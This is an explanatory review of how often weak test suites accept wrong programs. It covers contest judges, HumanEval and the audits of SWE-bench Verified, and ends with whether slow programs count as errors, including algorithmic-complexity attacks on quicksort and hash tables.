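These studies report different kinds of percentages. Some give the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while others give the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If a weak programmer submits 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, the suite accepts 45 of the wrong ones, and 31 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong programmer submits 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, the suite accepts 5 of the wrong ones, and 0.6 percent of the accepted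 programs are wrong. Some studies also count the problems with at least one wrong accepted program, which grows with the number of programs per problem.

### Benchmarks with weak tests

The highest figures come from a small AI model that made many attempts at each problem. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind researchers picked 50 problems that the model had solved from each of three collections of programming tasks and examined one accepted program per problem by hand. The model had written 200 programs for each HumanEval task, 10,000 for each APPS problem, and a million for each problem in CodeContests, DeepMind's own collection.

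| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests as published | 203.7 | 4% |

The 62 percent figure does not describe Codeforces itself, the source of many of the problems, because the site cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters and the researchers could copy only part of its suites. To fill the gap, the researchers made small random changes to the inputs they had, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input, and kept the input if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. The resulting 4 percent is 2 wrong programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 percent. That figure excludes programs that were correct but too slow, which were far more common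 than wrong ones.

A year later, Liu, Xia and colleagues strengthened the tests for HumanEval's 164 tasks in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task and generated many more by altering those, for instance by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

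They ran 26 models on both sets of tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent (145 tasks to 125), so about 14 percent of the functions the original tests accepted were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell by a similar proportion, from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. The models' ranking also changed, with ChatGPT solving three more tasks than Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests but six fewer on the new ones.

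One of ChatGPT's faulty functions was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them, then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. Python's usual implementation places small integers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so the numbers 1 to 7 come out in order but 8 comes out first. The original tests didn't expose the error, but when both lists were [6, 8, 1], the function returned [8, 1, 6].

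Liu, Xia and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution rejected every date on the 31st of a month because its author had left out a pair of brackets. The team rewrote all the reference solutions before using them as oracles.

More recent benchmarks have stronger tests. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent contests and adds tests designed to break wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) rechecked 216 AI-written repairs that passed its tests but differed from the known correct repair. The official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, rejected four of them, or 1.85 percent. The paper also cites another 2026 estimate for LiveCodeBench, 6.5 percent in a sample of 101. LeetCode's tests are also a finite suite, so the 1.85 percent excludes any error that both suites miss.

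*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that the original tests for 257 problems accepted an average of 8.27 percent of wrong programs, and that adding generated tests lowered this to 2.11 percent. The original tests accepted more than 5 percent of the wrong programs on 81 of the problems, and the larger suites still did so on 27.

Other benchmark designers avoid writing their own tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) sends programs to outside judges such as Codeforces because good test suites are "notoriously hard" to build. Its scores are therefore only as reliable as those judges.

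### Errors that official tests missed

*Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of an official judge, examined 541,552 programs that AtCoder had accepted on 939 problems. It found 3,440 bugs, about six per thousand programs, but 43.4 percent of the problems had at least one wrong program.

Tests that missed errors often scored well on common measures of test quality. AtCoder's tests ran every line in 88.2 percent of the wrong programs and had a perfect mutation score for 32.5 percent of them.

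In *TrickyBugs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) later reduced the list to 3,043 programs on 324 problems. They removed some C++ programs that read variables before giving them a value, because such a program's behaviour can depend on how it is compiled.

For each problem, the researchers wrote a random input generator by hand, used it to produce 100 legal inputs, and ran all the accepted programs on them. They treated the most common output as correct and the programs that disagreed as faulty. The most common output would have been wrong if most contestants had made the same mistake, so the researchers checked by hand the cases where fewer than 95 percent of the programs agreed. They also left out 48 problems with several correct answers.

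New discoveries levelled off after about 95 inputs per problem, which the researchers took as a sign that 100 were enough for their method. But random inputs stop finding new errors sooner than carefully designed ones. Xie and colleagues compared the two on known faulty programs for 24 Codeforces problems. After the first five inputs, on average, each further random input exposed another 0.4 percent of those programs, while each further input from an AI agent exposed another 2.6 percent.

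### An audit with designed inputs

Xie and colleagues used such agents instead of random generators in their 2026 audit of AtCoder. They chose 106 problems of medium difficulty, each with only one right answer for every input. For each problem, they took the first 200 accepted C++ programs from CodeNet, a public collection of contest submissions, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 programs, 8.9 percent of CodeNet's accepted C++ programs for those problems.

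Five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each received only the problem statement and one human solution, and produced up to 50 inputs per problem. On every problem, Codex wrote its own wrong solutions to use as targets. On nearly every problem, it also compared a wrong solution with the human one to find inputs on which their outputs differed.

Xie and colleagues did not rely on AtCoder's verdicts to decide whether a program was faulty. They required each failure to pass a chain of checks:

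1. **Expected output.** Eight accepted human solutions run on the input, and their agreement sets the expected output. The solution that the agent saw is one of the eight, so it can't decide the result alone.
2. **Legality.** A validator checks the input. An AI model wrote each validator from the problem statement, without seeing the inputs it would judge. The validator had to accept every official test and reject an empty file before the researchers used it.
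3. **Repetition.** The program must fail in the same way when it runs again on a fixed Linux machine.
4. **A larger vote.** A sample of 80 accepted programs runs on the same input. If most of them agree with the suspect program, the researchers withdraw the finding. In disputed cases, they use a brute-force solution.
5. **Rounding.** The researchers discard differences that come only from the way computers round decimal numbers.

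These checks reduced Codex's count by about a fifth:

| Reason for removal | Programs removed | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial count | – | 746 |
| The official tests had already made the program time out | 10 | 736 |
| The failure did not repeat | 7 | 729 |
| The larger vote supported the program | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

Of the 125 programs that the larger vote cleared, 123 were solutions to the same problem. On that problem, the eight reference solutions disagreed with most of a pool of 200 accepted programs. Trusting the eight would have made the final count about 21 percent too high. A majority of 200 can also be wrong, but withdrawing the findings was the cautious choice.

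As a final check, an AI model wrote a new solution for each problem without seeing the expected outputs. Xie and colleagues ran these solutions on 188 inputs that had exposed wrong answers, and report no disagreement with the expected outputs. However, they mention one problem where the new solution rested on the same misreading of the problem statement as the faulty programs, and brute force showed that the solution was wrong. For the programs that crashed, a separate review of the source code identified each cause.

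The 589 programs are 2.9 percent of the sample and are spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Most of them (545) printed a wrong answer, and the other 44 crashed. Grouping near-identical programs together still leaves 578 groups, so copying does not explain the number.

Each of the other four agents exposed between 514 and 597 faulty programs. Together, the five exposed at least 906, or 4.4 percent of the sample. This total excludes 24 programs that differed only by rounding and the 1,094 that the agents broke only with illegal inputs. A person checked a sample of 203 of the 906 findings and overturned none.

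The overlap between the agents' findings gives a rough estimate of how many programs in the sample are faulty. The four other agents together exposed 776 faulty programs, and Codex exposed 459 of those, or 59 percent. If Codex also found 59 percent of all the faulty programs, the sample would contain about 1,000. The real number is probably higher, because the agents tend to find the same easy errors.

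### What the official tests caught

The official suites were still better than any single agent's tests. Among the programs that AtCoder had rejected, Xie and colleagues found 1,136 that the official tests caught and Codex's tests missed. The ratio of 1,136 to 589 doesn't measure how much better the official suites are, because the 1,136 come from a pool of 26,682 rejected programs and the 589 from a pool of accepted ones. If AtCoder replaced its tests with Codex's, it would accept many wrong programs that it now rejects. Adding Codex's tests to the official ones avoids this.

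The comparison leaves out time-outs because nobody can now recover the time limits the problem setters intended. The official suites therefore score only 93.6 percent on the rejected programs, compared with 93.0 percent for Codex. Most of the programs missing from the official score fail the official tests only by timing out.

The AtCoder problems are older than the AI models, so the agents may have seen discussions of them in training. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, using a Claude agent whose training data ended in January. Various AI models made 1,964 attempts, and 596 of the programs passed the examples in the problem statements. At least one testing method made 63 of those programs fail, or 10.6 percent. This share is not comparable with the AtCoder figures because these programs had passed only the published examples,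 not a full test suite.

The test put the agent up against the methods of earlier studies. With up to 50 inputs per problem, they caught these shares of the 63 faulty programs:

| Method | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| Claude agent | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style changes to inputs | 71.1% |
| Random changes to inputs, as in CodeContests | 50.5% |
| Random inputs | 45.3% |

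The older methods were at a disadvantage. The CodeContests method normally alters hidden tests as well as the published examples, but here it had only the examples. EvalPlus was designed for Python functions, where the type of each input is known, but here it had to infer the types from plain text. The agent's lead over CodeContests+ is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 33 percentage points. With only 20 inputs per problem, the interval includes zero. The shares leave out any faulty program that every method missed.

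### Undiscovered errors on UOJ

Xu and colleagues looked for new errors on UOJ, where users had been hacking accepted programs for years. They drew more programs from problems with more successful hacks, then kept only those that still had a full score on the current tests, which included the inputs from earlier hacks. This left 5,060 programs with no known errors.

GPT-OSS-120B found errors in "over 10%" of these programs according to the main text, but in 269 of the 5,060, or 5.32 percent, according to an appendix. The lower figure comes from ten attempts at each program and the higher one from more attempts at the same programs, so the number of errors found roughly doubled with more searching.

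On about 30 problems, the model broke more than 5 percent of the programs, and on about 20 of those it broke more than 10 percent. These figures are easy to confuse with the previous two, but they cover only the problems with the weakest tests. Many other problems had far fewer errors.

Choosing problems with many past hacks raised the rate somewhat. In a uniform random sample of 4,854 accepted programs, GPT-OSS-120B broke 200, or 4.12 percent. This is the better estimate for UOJ as a whole with ten attempts per program. The two rates may be close because past hacks had already strengthened the tests for the problems users attacked most.

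### Why the figures are minimums and don't transfer

Each of these searches can miss errors, and a program stays in the "accepted" count until someone finds an input that breaks it. GPT-OSS-120B found more errors on UOJ when it made more attempts, and four more agents found 317 faulty programs on AtCoder beyond the 589 that Codex found.

The AtCoder study also left out whole groups of possible errors. It did not count slow programs, use problems with several right answers, or look for legal inputs that would break the 1,094 programs it had dropped.

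The counts are therefore minimums for the programs the researchers searched, but not necessarily for a whole platform. The AtCoder audit took the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, and a random sample could have given a rate above or below 2.9 percent. The early DeepMind figures are estimates from 50 programs each, so chance could have made them too high or too low.

Even on one site, the figures depend heavily on the sample and the method. The 2023 study of AtCoder found about six bugs per thousand programs, while Codex alone found 29 faulty programs per thousand. Better inputs probably account for part of the difference, but the audit also covered only medium-difficulty problems in C++. UOJ has many much harder olympiad problems, and the researchers there counted programs that ran out of time.

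The rate also depends on where the programs come from. On HumanEval's original tests, 30 percent of the accepted functions in DeepMind's sample were wrong, compared with about 14 percent of GPT-4's. DeepMind's small model had 200 attempts at each task, while GPT-4 had one. The researchers also checked the functions in different ways, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between the models. But a weak suite has more chances to accept a wrong program when a model submits many of them.

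## How many accepted patches to real software are wrong

Work on real software usually starts from an issue, a short report that describes a bug or asks for a change, often with a single example. Issues are seldom as exact as the specification of a contest problem. A developer writes a patch (a change to the code) to resolve the issue and adds a few tests to confirm that it works. If someone else later tries to solve the same issue in another way, those tests may miss mistakes that the first developer didn't make.

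It is also harder to agree on what counts as a mistake. Researchers who audit accepted patches count three different things as failures:

- The patch behaves wrongly. It leaves the reported problem unsolved for some legal input, or breaks something that used to work.
- The patch behaves differently from the reference patch, the one the project's developers accepted. Both may be acceptable.
- A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, would refuse the patch. The code may work but be hard to read or ignore the project's conventions.

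### Plausible patches in automated program repair

Researchers ran into this problem before AI models could fix issues. Early repair tools made many small changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version and kept one that passed. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence since then, including two influential papers from 2015. Qi and colleagues re-ran patches that earlier tools had reported as successes. Some passed the tests but damaged the program. Others only appeared to pass because the test scripts checked the output too loosely. For bugs in PHP, the scripts even relied partly on the patched interpreter to check its own test results. Smith and colleagues checked patches against a second set of tests that the repair tools had not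 used. Patches did better on the second set if the first had been more thorough. Novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the first set and failed the second.

Most of the plausible patches from such tools were wrong. Researchers later collected 1,988 of them from a tool called PraPR and labelled only 83, or 4 percent, as correct. There are usually far more ways to pass an incomplete set of tests than to fix the bug.

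AI models start with better guesses because they can read the issue, but many systems still use tests to choose and revise their patches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used AI-written tests this way on 449 tasks. Of the patches that passed these tests, 22 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33 percent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Revising the code with the same AI-written tests raised these shares to 25 and 36 percent. After revision, Claude had 22 more patches that passed the AI-written tests, but the number that passed them and failed the hidden tests rose by 14.

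### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind SWE-bench Verified, appeared in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from issues that the developers of 12 Python projects had already solved. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of test used. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and check that the model's patch has not broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

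Older repair benchmarks gave the tool a test that exposed the bug. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, point out that SWE-bench provides no such test, which is closer to a developer's situation when a new bug report arrives.

OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The reviewers mainly looked for unclear issues and for tests that would reject a correct patch, so their approval is weaker evidence of how many wrong patches the tests accept. By September 2025 the public ranking had 133 entries, 74 of them from companies.

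### Running the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they solved the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked what this misses by running all of each project's test files on 877 plausible patches that three AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of formatting and repeated the relevant tests 20 times to exclude unreliable ones.

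They found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8 percent, failed a test that the reference patch passed. Without these patches, the three systems' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average. One of the patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data in an old format, and the result did not match Django's existing decoder. The project already had a test that exposed the error, but SWE-bench did not run it.

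These 68 cases are the clearest evidence of wrong behaviour in any of the audits, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests without any particular AI patch in mind. The share is more than twice the 2.9 percent of accepted AtCoder programs that Codex broke, although people wrote those programs and AI systems wrote these patches.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write tests that would pass with one patch and fail with the other. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 percent), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

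One of the 22 was for SymPy, an algebra library. SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. The AI system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also made SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

If the 77 cases are typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches outside the 260 failed the developers' tests, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11 percent of the 877. If all the undecided cases were wrong too, the figure would be 31 percent. More testing would do little to narrow this range, because the researchers often saw both results and still couldn't tell which one the issue called for.

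### Weak tests and misread results

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add tests to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that partly overlaps with Verified. Two of the researchers reviewed each case in which a model's patch and the reference patch gave different results.

One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test removed values from both x and y. A patch from an IBM system dropped the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

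On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches on 26 tasks, or 15.7 percent of the patches that had passed those tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower unless the other 474 tasks have equally weak tests.

The team also found a fault in the scoring program, which reads test results from a log. If a test's name and result were on separate lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After the researchers fixed this fault, 79 patches that had counted as successes on SWE-bench Verified failed. The errors in these patches were overt, since the existing tests exposed them, but the benchmark had lost the results.

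With both corrections, 11 of the 45 entries examined on the Verified ranking changed places. The leader's score fell from 55.0 to 53.6 percent, which tied it with the second-place system.

### SWE-ABS attacks the tests

Some of the same researchers later found many more weak tests by writing wrong patches designed to pass them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process that uses GPT-5 in both stages.

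In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Another program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests do not run some of those lines, GPT-5 writes tests that do.

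The second stage is a form of mutation testing. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the reference patch that contain subtle mistakes but still pass the original tests. Three AI models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to reject it. If the new tests reject a version that behaves the same as the reference patch, they are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

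A Django task shows the kind of gap they were looking for. The developers wanted Django to hand the database password to PostgreSQL, a database system, through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Many AI patches don't:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # reference patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # AI patch
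```

The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion to text passed. They fail a new test with a numeric password, and Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the issue does not mention passwords that are not text, so the patches are wrong only if a numeric password is a legal input. A contest problem would specify this in its constraints.

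The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches with which the 30 highest-ranked systems had passed SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent, and at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches. The five systems at the top of the ranking fared as follows:

| System | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
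|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.80% | 62.20% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.40% | 65.40% | 2 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.80% | 61.20% | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.80% | 63.80% | 4 | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.40% | 61.80% | 5 | 6 |

The fact that all 30 systems changed rank overstates how much the order changed. Only 2.4 percentage points, or 12 tasks, had separated the top five, so small corrections could reorder them. The UTBoost tests lowered the scores of the same 30 systems by an average of 0.7 points and still changed 24 ranks. With the SWE-ABS tests, the correlation between the old order and the new one was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. Systems near the top mostly stayed near the top, while their scores fell by 14.56 points on average.

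GPT-5's initial tests, before either stage had refined them, caused most of that fall: they lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Covering the missing lines brought the fall to 11.30 points, and the altered patches accounted for the rest.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. Excluding the 53 tasks whose added tests were at first too specific leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2 percent of all the patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches and classified the errors. They attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the others to mishandled data types or boundary values. But they were looking for the cause of each failure, and their published categories don't include one for patches that might be correct. Wang and colleagues, who did allow for uncertainty, left two-thirds of their cases undecided.

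Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and more difficult benchmark that covers several programming languages, the same process lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points. That drop is not directly comparable with the 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified, because the researchers sampled only Pro tasks that at least one system had solved.

### Suites with no test for the fix

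SWE-bench tasks include at least one test that fails until someone fixes the issue. Ordinary projects often have no such test. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, one attempt at redoing each of 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. The researchers ran the projects' test suites where they could. Two doctoral students then inspected every patch, comparing it with the human version and tracing what it would do with inputs that triggered the bug.

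Of GPT-4o's 212 patches, 143 got as far as a test run, and 124 of those passed. The inspectors judged only 69 of the 212 patches correct, and nine of those were for a project with no test suite. At most 60 of the 124 passing patches were therefore correct, so at least 52 percent were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 64 percent for Ministral3 and at least 44 percent for Qwen3-Coder.

The gap between test results and inspection results was widest for FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. GPT-4o passed all 56 of its test runs, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 patches. Eight of the rejected patches changed nothing. Developers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so a model could leave the bug in place and still pass a suite that checked only the program's other functions.

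These rates probably overstate how often current systems make errors. The models were weak by late 2026 standards, and they could not run code or revise their answers. But a stronger model would not make the test suites better at detecting a missing fix.

### What maintainers would merge

Developers reject some patches that work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI patches as they would real contributions. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch.

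METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so a rejection is weak evidence that a patch behaves wrongly. Developers often disagree about patches. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

METR therefore measured the AI patches against the 68 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers.

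Some of the rejected patches behaved wrongly, because they failed to solve the issue or broke other code. Others were wordy or did not follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR does not conclude that AI models cannot write patches that maintainers would merge. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

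The audits of SWE-bench Verified produce such different percentages largely because they count different kinds of failure:

| Source | What counted as a failure | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failing another of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Failing new tests based on the issue and the reference patch | 19.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Differing from the reference patch on an AI-written test | 29.6% |
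| Ma and colleagues | Differing from the reference patch on an AI-written test | 31.5% |
| METR | A maintainer's refusal, after adjustment | About 50% |

Only the first row consists almost entirely of wrong behaviour. The second is probably mostly wrong behaviour, but it includes disputable cases like the numeric password. The next two rows mix errors with legitimate alternatives, and the last also includes differences of style and taste. The patches also come from different systems, so the rows do not form a single scale.

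### The standing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It did so mainly because its audit had found tests that reject correct patches and because it had evidence that models had been trained on some of the tasks, rather than because of wrongly accepted patches. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain tasks or their reference patches. Stricter tests cannot remove this advantage, because a patch copied from the reference passes every test that the reference passes.

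The research group Epoch AI once described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which a ranking would include the results of its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

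Some companies now report other benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced a new coding model in November, compares the model with its rivals on five benchmarks in its main table, none of which is SWE-bench Verified. One of the five is a new version of FrontierCode, which Cognition first published in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped to build FrontierCode, and its grading criteria are meant to show whether a maintainer would merge the patch (AI Beat, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest FrontierCode score in the table, at 47.3. Because the criteria cover more than correct behaviour, the score cannot be used to work out how many of the model's patches contain errors.

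## Whether a program that is too slow is wrong

Most of the audits in the last two sections looked for wrong outputs and crashes. A program can also fail by taking too long, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it incorrect. Whether slow programs are included greatly affects error counts, since close to a third of the programs with known covert errors in UOJ-Bench fail by running out of time.

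### Worst-case running time

A program's running time depends on the size of its input, n, and on what the input contains. Its worst-case running time for a given n is the largest number of steps it takes on any legal input of that size. If the input becomes 1,000 times as large, this number grows by a factor of about 1,000 when it is proportional to n, and by a factor of about a million when it is proportional to n², as in a quadratic program.

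A test exposes a slow program only if its input is both large and arranged in a way that makes the program slow. Handwritten tests usually have inputs that are too small. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an algorithm that takes about n³ steps with one that takes about n². With n = 4, they take about 64 and 16 steps, and both finish within microseconds. A random generator can easily produce large inputs but rarely produces the worst arrangement.

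Slowness is also easy to overlook. A small test can run the slow code and get the right output, so a tester who checks only coverage and outputs sees nothing unusual.

### Two programs that are fast on most inputs

The submission to the USACO problem "Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples" that scored 100 on the official tests runs a loop c² times for each group of c cows with the same strategy. In the code that Deng and colleagues publish, this loop only adds up consecutive numbers. The total number of runs is the sum of the squares of the group sizes, so with 200,000 cows it depends heavily on the grouping:

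| Grouping | Inner loop runs | Time at a billion runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 groups of 1 | 200,000 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 200 groups of 1,000 | 200 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 group of 200,000 | 40 billion | 40 seconds |

The official tests could therefore have included the maximum number of cows, and even groups of 1,000, without exposing the problem. Arbiter, which found the breaking input, examined the running time only after checking 2,000 random cases for wrong answers and finding none.

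*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program whose speed depends on the shape of a tree. Every node except the root is linked to one parent, and each link has a length. The task is to add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A simple program walks from each node up to the root, adding the lengths on the way. Each walk crosses at most d links, where d is the depth of the tree, so the program takes at most about n × d steps for n nodes.

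A common way to generate a random tree is to join each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one. The depth of such a tree grows like the logarithm of n, and is typically below 20 for 1,000 nodes and below 30 for 100,000. But a tree can be a chain, where every node but the last has one child. The walks then take 0, 1, 2, up to n − 1 steps, for a total of n(n − 1)/2.

| Nodes | Steps on a typical random tree | Steps on a chain |
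|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 20,000 | 499,500 |
| 100,000 | under 3 million | 4,999,950,000 |

Only the large chain is likely to make the program exceed a limit of a second or two, and the random generator would almost never produce one. Even with 20 nodes, it makes a perfect chain only about once in 10¹⁷ tries. The problem is easy to fix once the programmer notices it. A program that starts at the root and works downwards can find each node's distance by adding one length to its parent's distance, which takes about n steps whatever the tree's shape.

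### Attacks on sorting and hash tables

Standard library functions can have the same weakness. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item as the pivot and compares it with all the others. It puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, sorting n items takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons. If every pivot is one of the smallest items left, each round removes only a few items and the total grows like n².

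Most versions of quicksort choose their pivots by a fixed rule, so their speed depends on whether the data is "random enough", as research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) explains. Programmers have long known to avoid rules that fail on data already in order. McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, showed how to defeat almost any rule without reading the code. C's sorting function, `qsort`, relies on its caller to supply a function that compares two items. McIlroy supplied one that invents the items' values during the sort:

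1. At the start, no item has a value. The function treats an undecided item as larger than any item that has one.
2. When `qsort` compares two undecided items, the function gives one of them the lowest value still free. It chooses the item it suspects of being the pivot, which is the undecided item it saw most recently. This is a good guess because quicksort compares the pivot with one item after another.
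3. The pivot is now smaller than every item still undecided, so nearly everything ends up on the same side of it, and the next round is almost as long as the last.

When the sort finishes, the attacker can save the invented values as an ordinary list. A version of quicksort that makes no random choices will be just as slow each time it sorts that list.

The operating system OpenBSD includes a version of McIlroy's program in its tests, along with the number of comparisons that four sorting methods made on 4,096 items. Quicksort with random pivots made 8,388,649, almost exactly half of 4,096². A quicksort that Bentley and McIlroy designed made 1,645,585. Heapsort, which has no quadratic worst case, made 48,233. Introsort, which begins as quicksort but switches to heapsort when the splits go badly, made 151,580.

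Random pivots did not help in that experiment because the function chose each value after seeing which items the sort compared. They do help against a test file, because its author has to set the values before the program picks its pivots.

Hash tables have a similar weakness. A hash table calculates a number from each item and uses it to choose which of many short lists to store the item in. Lookups are normally fast because the program searches only one list. If an attacker picks items that all go into the same list, the program has to search through everything stored so far, and adding n different items takes about n²/2 comparisons. The program still gives the right answer because a hash table compares the items themselves, whereas the hash collisions that CodeHacker exploited made programs treat different strings as equal.

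Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, used this attack against two versions of the programming language Perl, the web proxy Squid, and Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. They overloaded a dedicated Bro server by sending data more slowly than a typical dial-up modem does. After six minutes, the server was using all of its processor time and dropping as much as 71 percent of its traffic. They recommend universal hashing as a defence. The program picks its hash function at random from a large family, so an attacker can't work out in advance which items will collide. They found it about as fast as common hash functions.

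*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* lists programs that search for text patterns as another possible target. For a server such as Bro, it makes little difference that each answer would eventually have been right, because any traffic it drops goes unexamined, and an intruder could exploit that.

### Whether to count a time-out as an error

Those who count time-outs as errors argue that the time limit is part of the problem. A contest organiser chooses the limit and the largest input together, so that only a fast enough algorithm will pass. Without them, a program could solve the tree problem by simply walking up the tree. Xu and colleagues follow this view in UOJ-Bench, where they ask a model for any legal input on which the program prints a wrong answer or runs out of time. UOJ gives the model credit for either.

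The main objection is that the result depends on the machine and the compiler. The old submissions that Xu and colleagues dropped from UOJ-Bench went from failing to passing when the site upgraded its hardware, although the programs and problem statements had not changed. Some compilers can replace a loop that adds up consecutive numbers with a formula, so a loop like the one in the USACO program may be slow with one compiler and instant with another.

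Xie and colleagues had a different reason for excluding time-outs from their AtCoder audit. They couldn't tell whether a problem's setter had meant a particular slow approach to pass, even though they knew the stated time limit and their judge enforced it with an extra half-second allowed.

This choice is the main reason the official tests scored only 93.6 percent on programs that AtCoder itself had rejected. The tests got no credit for 1,696 of these programs, even though 90.9 percent of the 1,696 exceeded the time limit. Each program that timed out also printed a wrong answer or crashed on some other set of tests, so a judge that reports only a time-out hides the second fault. The official tests no longer rejected the other 154 programs on the researchers' machine.

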